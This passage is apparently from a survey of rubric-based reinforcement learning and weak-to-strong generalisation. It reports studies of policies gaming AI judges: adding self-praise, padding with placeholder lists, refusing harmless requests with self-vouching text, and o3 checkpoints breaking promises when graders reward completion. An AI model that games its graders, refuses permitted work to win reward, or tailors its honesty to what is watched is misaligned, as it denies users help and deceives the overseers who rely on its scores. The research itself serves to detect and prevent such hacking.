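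These gains required 112 judge calls per group of responses, compared with eight for the simplest methods, and nearly 30 times as many judge tokens. Judging all the criteria for a pair in one call reduced the calls to 28, and the score was still 62.2. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, which may have exaggerated the gains.

### Changing the criteria during training

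As a policy improves, it learns to meet some criteria every time. Such a criterion adds the same amount to the reward of every response in a group, so subtracting the group's average cancels it out. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, whether pass or fail. Judging those criteria was largely wasted effort under a weighted sum.

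*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts training with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one gets 1/8. This helps the policy learn the new criterion without forgetting the old ones. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of responses on each criterion, and a response's reward for that criterion is its win rate.

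The approach depends on the model being better at recognising good stories than at writing them. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 models choose the best of several of their own stories. A stronger judge preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and model size.

After training, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark. Training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores reached 57.5% and stopped improving much earlier. On a second writing benchmark, the scores were much closer, at 80.9 and 80.3 respectively. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved the HealthBench score by 14.6% over the original model.

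*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only criteria on which every current response gets full marks. It keeps criteria that every response fails, since the policy may still learn to meet them. In one example, all eight film scripts included everything the user had asked for, so the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script got no marks on it because the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, but the supernatural events were left unexplained.

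One study compared criteria that reward a desired quality with criteria that penalise a flaw seen in the current responses. The policy, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote video scripts that were scored out of 100.

| Training rubric | Average script score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward desired qualities | 74.0 |
| Mixture of both kinds | 74.6 |
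| Replacements that penalise flaws | 75.8 |

Penalising flaws may work better because it leaves the policy free to correct them in different ways. These criteria also separated the responses more often. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, but human judges also preferred the flaw-focused version. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, and their majority votes favoured the flaw-focused version in 38 pairs and the fixed version in 13, with no clear winner in nine. The gains on other writing tasks were small, such as a rise from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on WritingBench.

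### Training models to write research plans

Testing a research plan by carrying it out can take months, and several different plans may be equally good. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from published papers. A language model reads a paper, describes its research problem, and writes a reference plan and 15 criteria that a good plan should meet. A second model keeps the best ten. This produced 6,872 training problems from machine learning papers, along with others from medicine and eight quantitative subjects.

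The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plans. Grading is easier than writing the plan because the grader is given the criteria and the reference plan. The grader also checks each part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of the guidelines. The reward is the share of criteria met, with a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words, because longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria.

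Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 problems, both overall and on specific qualities. Three experts judged the plans for each problem, with 45 minutes for each judgment, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

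| Quality | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4 |
| Investigates the question soundly | 72.5 |
| Is clear to carry out | 43.7 |
| Is feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4 |

The trained model's plans were more thorough but harder to carry out. Goel and colleagues think the grader was poor at judging cost and effort, so the reward didn't discourage complexity. The experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan, so a grader can have mostly sensible criteria and still reward the wrong things. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% reflects the experts' predictions.

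In tests on a smaller model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the original model met 12.0% of the criteria. Reinforcement learning raised this to 29.7%, but only to about 20% without either the general guidelines or the criteria for each problem. Fine-tuning on the reference plans lowered it to 3.4%. The fine-tuned model copied the plans' style but began to ignore explicit instructions. The reference plans were also weak demonstrations, meeting only 24.1% of the criteria.

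### When the question gives away the criteria

In one of Goel and colleagues' problems, the task is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The method should be "fully automated" according to the prompt, and one of the criteria requires this too. A policy can satisfy that criterion just by repeating the prompt.

In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage. They asked a language model whether each criterion could be inferred from the question alone. The model judged that 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning test set could be, as could 11.9% of those in HealthBench. Checking stated requirements is still useful, since a plan that ignores the budget is a bad plan. But if many criteria repeat the question, a policy can earn much of the reward by paraphrasing it.

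PaperGym writes the question from a paper's research goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A model then proposes ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and reference answer together, merges the two lists, and keeps the ten most important. Leakage fell to 3.7%, but the model that measured it also wrote PaperGym's criteria.

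Wang and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3-1.7B on Goel and colleagues' machine learning problems. Each version wrote a plan for each problem, and a language model chose the best of the three. The version trained on PaperGym won 58.1% of the time, the version trained on another rubric dataset, RubricHub Science, won 28.2%, and the untrained model won 13.7%.

The datasets also differ in subject matter and in who wrote the criteria, so less leakage may not be the main reason for this advantage. In a separate comparison, criteria written from the question alone worked slightly better than those written with the reference answer, scoring 13.2 against 12.3 on a test of proposed methods. Using both kinds together gave a score of 14.2.

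Wang and colleagues also used the rubric before reinforcement learning, when they trained the policy to imitate the token probabilities that the same model produced when it could see the criteria. This gives feedback on every token, while a rubric reward gives one number for the whole plan. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on five benchmarks was 33.7 before training, 35.9 after reinforcement learning alone and 38.6 after both stages.

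### How much depends on who writes the rubric

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey research on rubrics in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and report that rubric quality has a large effect on judges' accuracy. In one study of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics tended to focus on format and length and to miss unstated needs, such as whether a task was feasible or safe. In another study, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

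These findings seem to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' result that model-written rubrics worked as well as human-written ones. The difference may be that their model was given a good reference answer. Without one, its rubrics did worse than the human-written ones.

The model that writes a rubric can also do research first. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have it search for facts and common mistakes before writing the criteria. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with rubrics from different writers. GPT-5's rubrics worked especially well for broad research questions, while Gemini's gave the most even results across research and exam questions. When the eight-billion-parameter model wrote its own rubrics, it first improved on exam questions but got worse at research tasks, then recovered on the research tasks in later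 rounds. The choice of rubric writer therefore affects which skills the trained model learns, as well as how much it improves.

Within one pipeline, the model that writes the rubrics can matter more than the model that prepares the data. The score on proposed methods fell from 14.2 to 13.2 when Wang and colleagues used the weaker Qwen3-8B to extract information from papers, and to 12.2 when they used it to write the rubrics.

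### What a rubric cannot express

A weighted sum can't represent criteria that depend on each other. Suppose a family needs either a rental car or train tickets, and buying both wastes money. If the rubric has one criterion for each, a plan that includes both gets the highest score. No choice of weights can make both good plans outscore both bad ones, because the scores for "car only" and "train only" always add up to the same total as the scores for "both" and "neither". A single criterion, "includes exactly one of the two", solves the problem, but only if the rubric's writer anticipates it. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure when one criterion makes sense only if a response meets another, so that a response earns credit for details that build on a mistake.

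A rubric also omits whatever its writer didn't think of or couldn't put into words, such as what makes a story moving. Chen and colleagues describe a theorem that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some possible measure of true quality is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. This worst-case result doesn't show that a particular rubric is bad, but it does mean that no fixed list can suit every task, which supports writing new criteria for each prompt.

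Rubrics handle multiple good answers better than a single reference answer does, because very different plans can meet every criterion. But the weights still impose one view of how much each criterion matters. If half of travellers would pay more for comfort and the other half want the cheapest trip, averaging their weights produces a rubric that represents neither group. Separate rubrics would preserve the difference, provided the policy's input indicates which kind of traveller the plan is for.

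## What happens when training pushes on the score

Developers usually test a judge by checking how often it ranks a fixed set of outputs correctly. A judge can do very well on that test and still be a poor reward, because training changes which outputs it has to score.

Suppose a judge scores essays perfectly, except that it adds one point to any essay containing self-praise. If one ordinary essay in 1,000 contains it, the flaw can affect only about 0.2% of comparisons between randomly chosen essays. Now suppose a policy's essays start with the same rate of self-praise and are equally good except that self-praise makes an essay 0.2 points worse. The judge therefore scores the self-praising essays 0.8 points higher. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the earlier formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of self-praise by e^(0.8/0.1), or about 3,000. Self-praise then appears in 75% of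 the policy's essays, which raises their average score by 0.6 and lowers their average quality by 0.15.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as over-optimisation, in learned reward models in 2023. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), they found that quality at first rose with the reward model's score, then fell as training continued. Later researchers tried combining several reward models or separating out the effect of length, which meant training extra reward models. The newer studies examine whether rubrics, which spell out what counts as good, have the same problem.

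### Measuring the gap with a second judge

In the usual test, two judges score the same outputs. The proxy judge supplies the training reward, and a stronger gold judge only monitors progress. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the proxy and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold judge. Every 20 training steps, both judges scored the policy's responses to prompts outside the training data.

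For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and many responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The gold judge is also a model, so its scores can be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the proxy score rises, so they look at how the curves diverge and don't interpret the size of the gap. But a gold judge's errors can change as the outputs change. If it penalizes long answers more than people do, its scores may fall when human ratings wouldn't. Its scores may also stay high during a real decline if it shares a bias with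 the proxy judge, as AI judges often do.

### When the judge gives wrong marks

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated faults of the judge from faults of the rubric. To study the judge, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in place of a single gold judge. The panel's members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

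Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o mini (weaker) or GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three members of a panel rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
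|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An inconsistent judge also gives some new credits by chance, so a rise in the share that are undeserved is better evidence of hacking than the starting share. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credits from the weak judge were undeserved. That run's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving when training ended.

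The judges' 53,447 mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might accept a Rome plan that names a museum when the criterion also requires its opening hours. In 35%, the judge treated an unstated point as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

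Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses, and then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising to the end of the run, or nearly to the end, so it could not show when to stop.

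### Deliberately biased judges

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, an environment with a known bias. One judge gives a clean score, and a second checks for a single feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

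r = clean score + 0.5b

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean judge may have biases of its own, but the researchers can see exactly how much of the reward comes from the one they added.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench, with four features on each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover. The table shows when hacking began and how strongly the feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

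| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone (blessings) | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy generally exploited a feature sooner if good responses already tended to have it. One explanation is that rewarding good responses also makes their incidental features more common. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. Both cases of self-praise began so late that a 300-step trial would have missed them.

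Hacking also reduced performance. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The damage didn't always show up on benchmarks with AI judges. On VerInstruct, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score on a separate test of instruction following from 31.7 to 23.7, but the score on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better response, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5.

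Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking by comparing outputs from different stages of training, without seeing the clean scores. It detected all six cases and located the start of each to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each step's outputs separately missed three.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

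Suppose one response beats its group's average by 3 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 1.5 points. But the first response's lead is either 3 or 0, with a variance of 2.25, while the second's has a variance of 0.75. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise makes the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion, though they haven't shown that this is why the method works.

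The table gives the average gold scores between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be due to chance. A second run of the four-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. The largest science gain is more convincing, but dropout only slowed the decline. The larger model's gold score on science peaked at 67.5 without dropout, so stopping there would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout. Finding that peak requires a second judge or some other reliable warning sign.

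Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped independently, the requirement is removed only one time in eight. Dropping the three as a group removes it half the time. Dropping criteria in groups raised the gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare medical responses from the original model with those from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows how the panel's ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

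| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of a flaw. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the responses grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

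This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics. The panel may also dislike length more than doctors or patients do. But that can't fully explain the lower ratings, because the ratings for factual correctness fell too.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for criteria missing from a rubric before training starts. One model tries to write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. The revised rubric also checks the location.

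When one of two responses was known to be better, the revised rubrics identified it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. The method can catch only defects that the attacking model produces and the independent judge recognises.

A stronger training judge corrects wrong marks, and Rubric Dropout makes them harder to exploit, but neither adds a missing criterion. Revising the rubric adds criteria but doesn't correct a judge that misapplies a clear one. It can still make mistakes less likely by splitting criteria that have several parts.

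### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more capable judge would at least solve the problem of wrong marks. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used these judges to train three policies.

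All the policies trained with direct judges eventually hacked them. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking, and neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it. But policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses didn't predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8.

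The reasoning judges had succeeded by the two-judge test, but one of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text vouching for the refusal. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 examples they checked. The gold judge still gave these responses high scores after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

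The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without this step led to ordinary hacking, which the gold judge detected. This may be because imitating the reasoning also copied the gold judge's blind spots, so the same trick worked on both. A panel of models from different companies should be harder to fool, but it could still be fooled, since GPT-4.1 also accepted the trick. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick only by reading the responses.

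### When judges prefer AI writing

Some AI judges prefer AI writing even before training begins. In September 2026, Meta researchers removed sections from published computer science papers and asked models to write replacements of similar length. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that AI judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. With standard model-written rubrics, the replacements scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to reward breadth and penalise experts' deliberate omissions.

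To fix this, the researchers revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher than the models'. They then train a model with those rubrics and repeat the process to find new weaknesses. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a later technical report from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), presents this method as a way to make research agents communicate better.

After training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 9.60 for papers on the least favourable of three learned rubrics, where expert writing scored 10. On Wikipedia articles it improved only from 2.7 to 4.0. The human evidence is 38 blind judgments. Researchers comparing sections for their own papers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18, and readers preferred its stories 19 times out of 20.

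Results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance, but they show only that the model improved on its untrained version. No person compared its writing with the experts', so the score of 9.60 depends on rubrics that the researchers admit may still favour their model. The method also assumes that the expert's version is better, which is reasonable for most published papers but could penalise a good section that takes a different approach.

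### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A policy can discover a judge's weakness by trial and error, without representing the judge. A model could also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which researchers call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training.

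A model can act on a belief about graders without stating it, so checking its written reasoning isn't enough. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then tested the copies on a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

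| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations based on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Training a different model to hack rewards raised its sensitivity to the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

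These results come from coding and honesty tests on one company's training run, so applying them to essays or research plans is an inference. If they do carry over, a model could guess what AI judges tend to like and write for them from the start, rather than stumbling on self-praise after hundreds of steps, as in CHERRL. A high score from a new judge would then be weaker evidence of quality, because the model might have anticipated that judge's preferences too. Good behaviour under grading also wouldn't show what the model does when it believes nobody is grading it.

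## When the supervisor is weaker than the model

Many of these checks need a better judge than the one used in training. Once a model is better at a task than any available supervisor, no such judge is available, and the training labels contain mistakes that the model might not have made itself.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model (the student) on those labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

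(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

A student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels can be judged by how much it closes the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would reach with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the student would score 80% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. On yes-or-no language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, and nearly 80% with an added loss that encouraged confident predictions. Results were much worse for reward models.

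Burns and colleagues think this works because the student already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only have to bring it out. They warn that their setup may be too easy. Pretraining text contains plenty of human-level work but little superhuman work, and a large model may imitate human mistakes more easily than those of a small model.

Demonstrations and programs make the problem harder. Detecting an error in a yes-or-no label reveals the right answer, but detecting one in a program doesn't reveal a correct program. Demonstrations also contain much more detail than labels, and next-token cross-entropy trains the student to reproduce all of it, including the wrong steps. A teacher's scores can all be slightly too high without any single score looking wrong. When several answers are good, the student's answer can differ from the teacher's without either being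 wrong.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for numerical labels, the student must improve on the teacher under certain conditions. Let g be the function that gives the true scores, w the teacher's and s the student's. The squared distance between two of these functions is their average squared difference over all inputs.

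The proof assumes that the set of functions the student can learn contains g (realisability) and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. With unlimited weak labels, training with squared loss picks the function in the set that is closest to w, which is called the projection of w onto the set.

Picture the set as a region with w outside it, s at the nearest point of the region and g somewhere inside. The lines from s to w and from s to g must meet at an angle of at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, moving slightly from s towards g would bring the student closer to w, and convexity guarantees that those in-between points are available. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides:

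E(w − g)² ≥ E(w − s)² + E(s − g)²

The algebra follows the same steps. A point that is a fraction t of the way from s to g has a squared distance from w of

E(w − s)² − 2t E[(w − s)(g − s)] + t² E(g − s)²

This can't be less than E(w − s)², because s is the closest point. When t is tiny the last term is negligible, so E[(w − s)(g − s)] can't be positive. Expanding the teacher's error gives

E(w − g)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − g)² − 2E[(w − s)(g − s)]

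and the final term can only increase the total. The student's error is therefore at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement.

Suppose an essay's true score is twice its number of sound arguments, and the student can learn any straight-line relationship between the two.

| Sound arguments | True score | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
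| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |

The teacher's average squared error is 1.5, the disagreement is 1.25 and the student's error is 0.25, which is the difference. The student avoided the errors that no straight line could fit, but it learned the teacher's average bias of half a point too high. A more flexible student that could fit any cubic curve would match all four of the teacher's scores and be no more accurate than the teacher.

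A developer can measure the disagreement without knowing any true scores, and in experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the student's gain closely matched it. But a large disagreement can be a bad sign if the assumptions fail. A student that has to give every essay the same score would choose 5.5. Its disagreement with the teacher would be 6.25, but its error would be 5.25, far worse than the teacher's, because none of the functions it can learn produces the true scores. Charikar and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the best available function moves away from the truth. If that function has an error of ε, the bound gains a term proportional to √ε.

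The set of predictions a student can make should also be convex, because otherwise the student can be less accurate than its teacher. Suppose a student can give an essay only a 1 or a 9, the true score is 1, and the teacher gives it 5.5. The student picks 9 because it is closer to 5.5, so its squared error is 64, compared with 20.25 for the teacher. Fine-tuning only a model's last linear layer to predict a number satisfies the convexity condition. A student that must output a valid program or ranking generally doesn't satisfy it, because there may be no valid output between two programs or rankings.

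### Beyond squared error

Squared loss is one of the tangent-line losses that elicit the mean, known as Bregman divergences. Write D(a, b) for the gap at a between the convex function and its tangent at b. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, use a known version of the triangle inequality above for these divergences:

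D(g, w) ≥ D(g, s) + D(s, w)

Here s is the function in the student's set that minimizes D(s, w), and the set must still be convex and contain g. KL divergence is one example of D. It differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction, so the result also covers classification.

The guarantee requires the student to minimise KL(student‖teacher), while ordinary cross-entropy on the teacher's labels minimises KL(teacher‖student). The guarantee also requires a convex set of classifiers, which the usual ones don't form, since averaging the probabilities of two logistic classifiers doesn't generally give another logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments, the gain tracked the disagreement well with k at about 100.

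Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid both assumptions by averaging over many possible training runs. For squared loss, this amounts to limiting the size of the cross term E[(w − s)(g − s)] instead of proving its sign. The bound then has an extra term equal to twice the student's typical error multiplied by its typical distance from the average of the teachers that could have produced that student. The term is small if the student learns what those teachers have in common rather than their individual quirks. Combining the two directions of cross-entropy also improved students in their experiments.

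The more closely a student imitates a weaker teacher, the less it can improve on that teacher. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in classification, the student's improvement is at most proportional to the square root of KL(teacher‖student), the divergence between their predictions. Ordinary training reduces this divergence, so training too long on weak labels can undo the gain.

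### When the weak labels are biased

If the teacher in the essay example had added one point to every true score, the straight-line student would have matched the teacher's scores exactly and also scored every essay one point too high, even with more essays to train on.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that label refinement, a more elaborate method, has a similar problem. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, and assume that alignment changes only how often the model uses each one. The weak teacher demonstrates the right concept imperfectly, so a strong model trained directly on the teacher's outputs learns those imperfections. In label refinement, the strong model instead sees some of the weak examples and writes new answers, which become the training data.

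Refinement works better because the strong model uses its own version of the concept, but it has to infer the concept from the weak examples. Suppose we want a model that always uses one persona, and the strong model identifies that persona from the weak examples only 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined answers will use the wrong persona, no matter how many answers the strong model writes.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, neither direct training on weak labels nor refinement generally recovers the target, even with unlimited data. A third procedure recovers it by separating the concepts in the strong model's own outputs, finding the one closest to the weak examples, and training on the strong model's version of that concept. They describe this procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test with GPT-4o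 mini, direct training reduced accuracy, refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona, and the third procedure did both.

This is consistent with the projection result, which guarantees that a student improves on its teacher but not that it reaches the truth. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses training step by step and similarly finds that a well-pretrained student improves at first, then stops at a level set by the teacher's bias. In tests on hundreds of partly trained Pythia and OLMo models, students began to beat their teachers only after enough pretraining.

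### Repairing the demonstrations

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. They fine-tuned a small model on correct demonstrations for half of each dataset and had it write demonstrations for the other half. To simulate unreliable comparisons, they trained another copy of the small model to tell correct demonstrations from worse ones written by versions of the first model saved during training.

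The table shows the four settings.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Correct final answer |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Correct final answer |
| Database queries (BIRD) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Correct result when run |
| Safe instruction following (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o's preference over a reference answer |

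Students fine-tuned on the unreliable demonstrations beat their supervisors in every setting, but performed well below students trained on correct demonstrations. Developers would normally then use comparisons between responses to improve the student further. Ye and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without training a separate reward model. DPO improved the student little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

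The likely reason is that the KL penalty, which limits how far the student drifts from its starting point, had conflicting effects. With a weak penalty, the student learned to exploit mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but also stopped the student from unlearning the errors it had copied from the demonstrations. When Ye and colleagues used perfectly reliable comparisons instead, DPO did improve the student, and weaker penalties worked better.

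Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the comparisons to fix the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it didn't train on, since it may have memorised mistakes in its own half.
4. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new response with the current demonstration.
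5. Replace demonstrations where the supervisor prefers the new response, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.

A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on the updated dataset, so it doesn't inherit the previous student's errors directly. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Mistral 7B solved with Gemma 2B as its supervisor.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
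|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with a loss designed for noisy comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| DPO comparing new responses with demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

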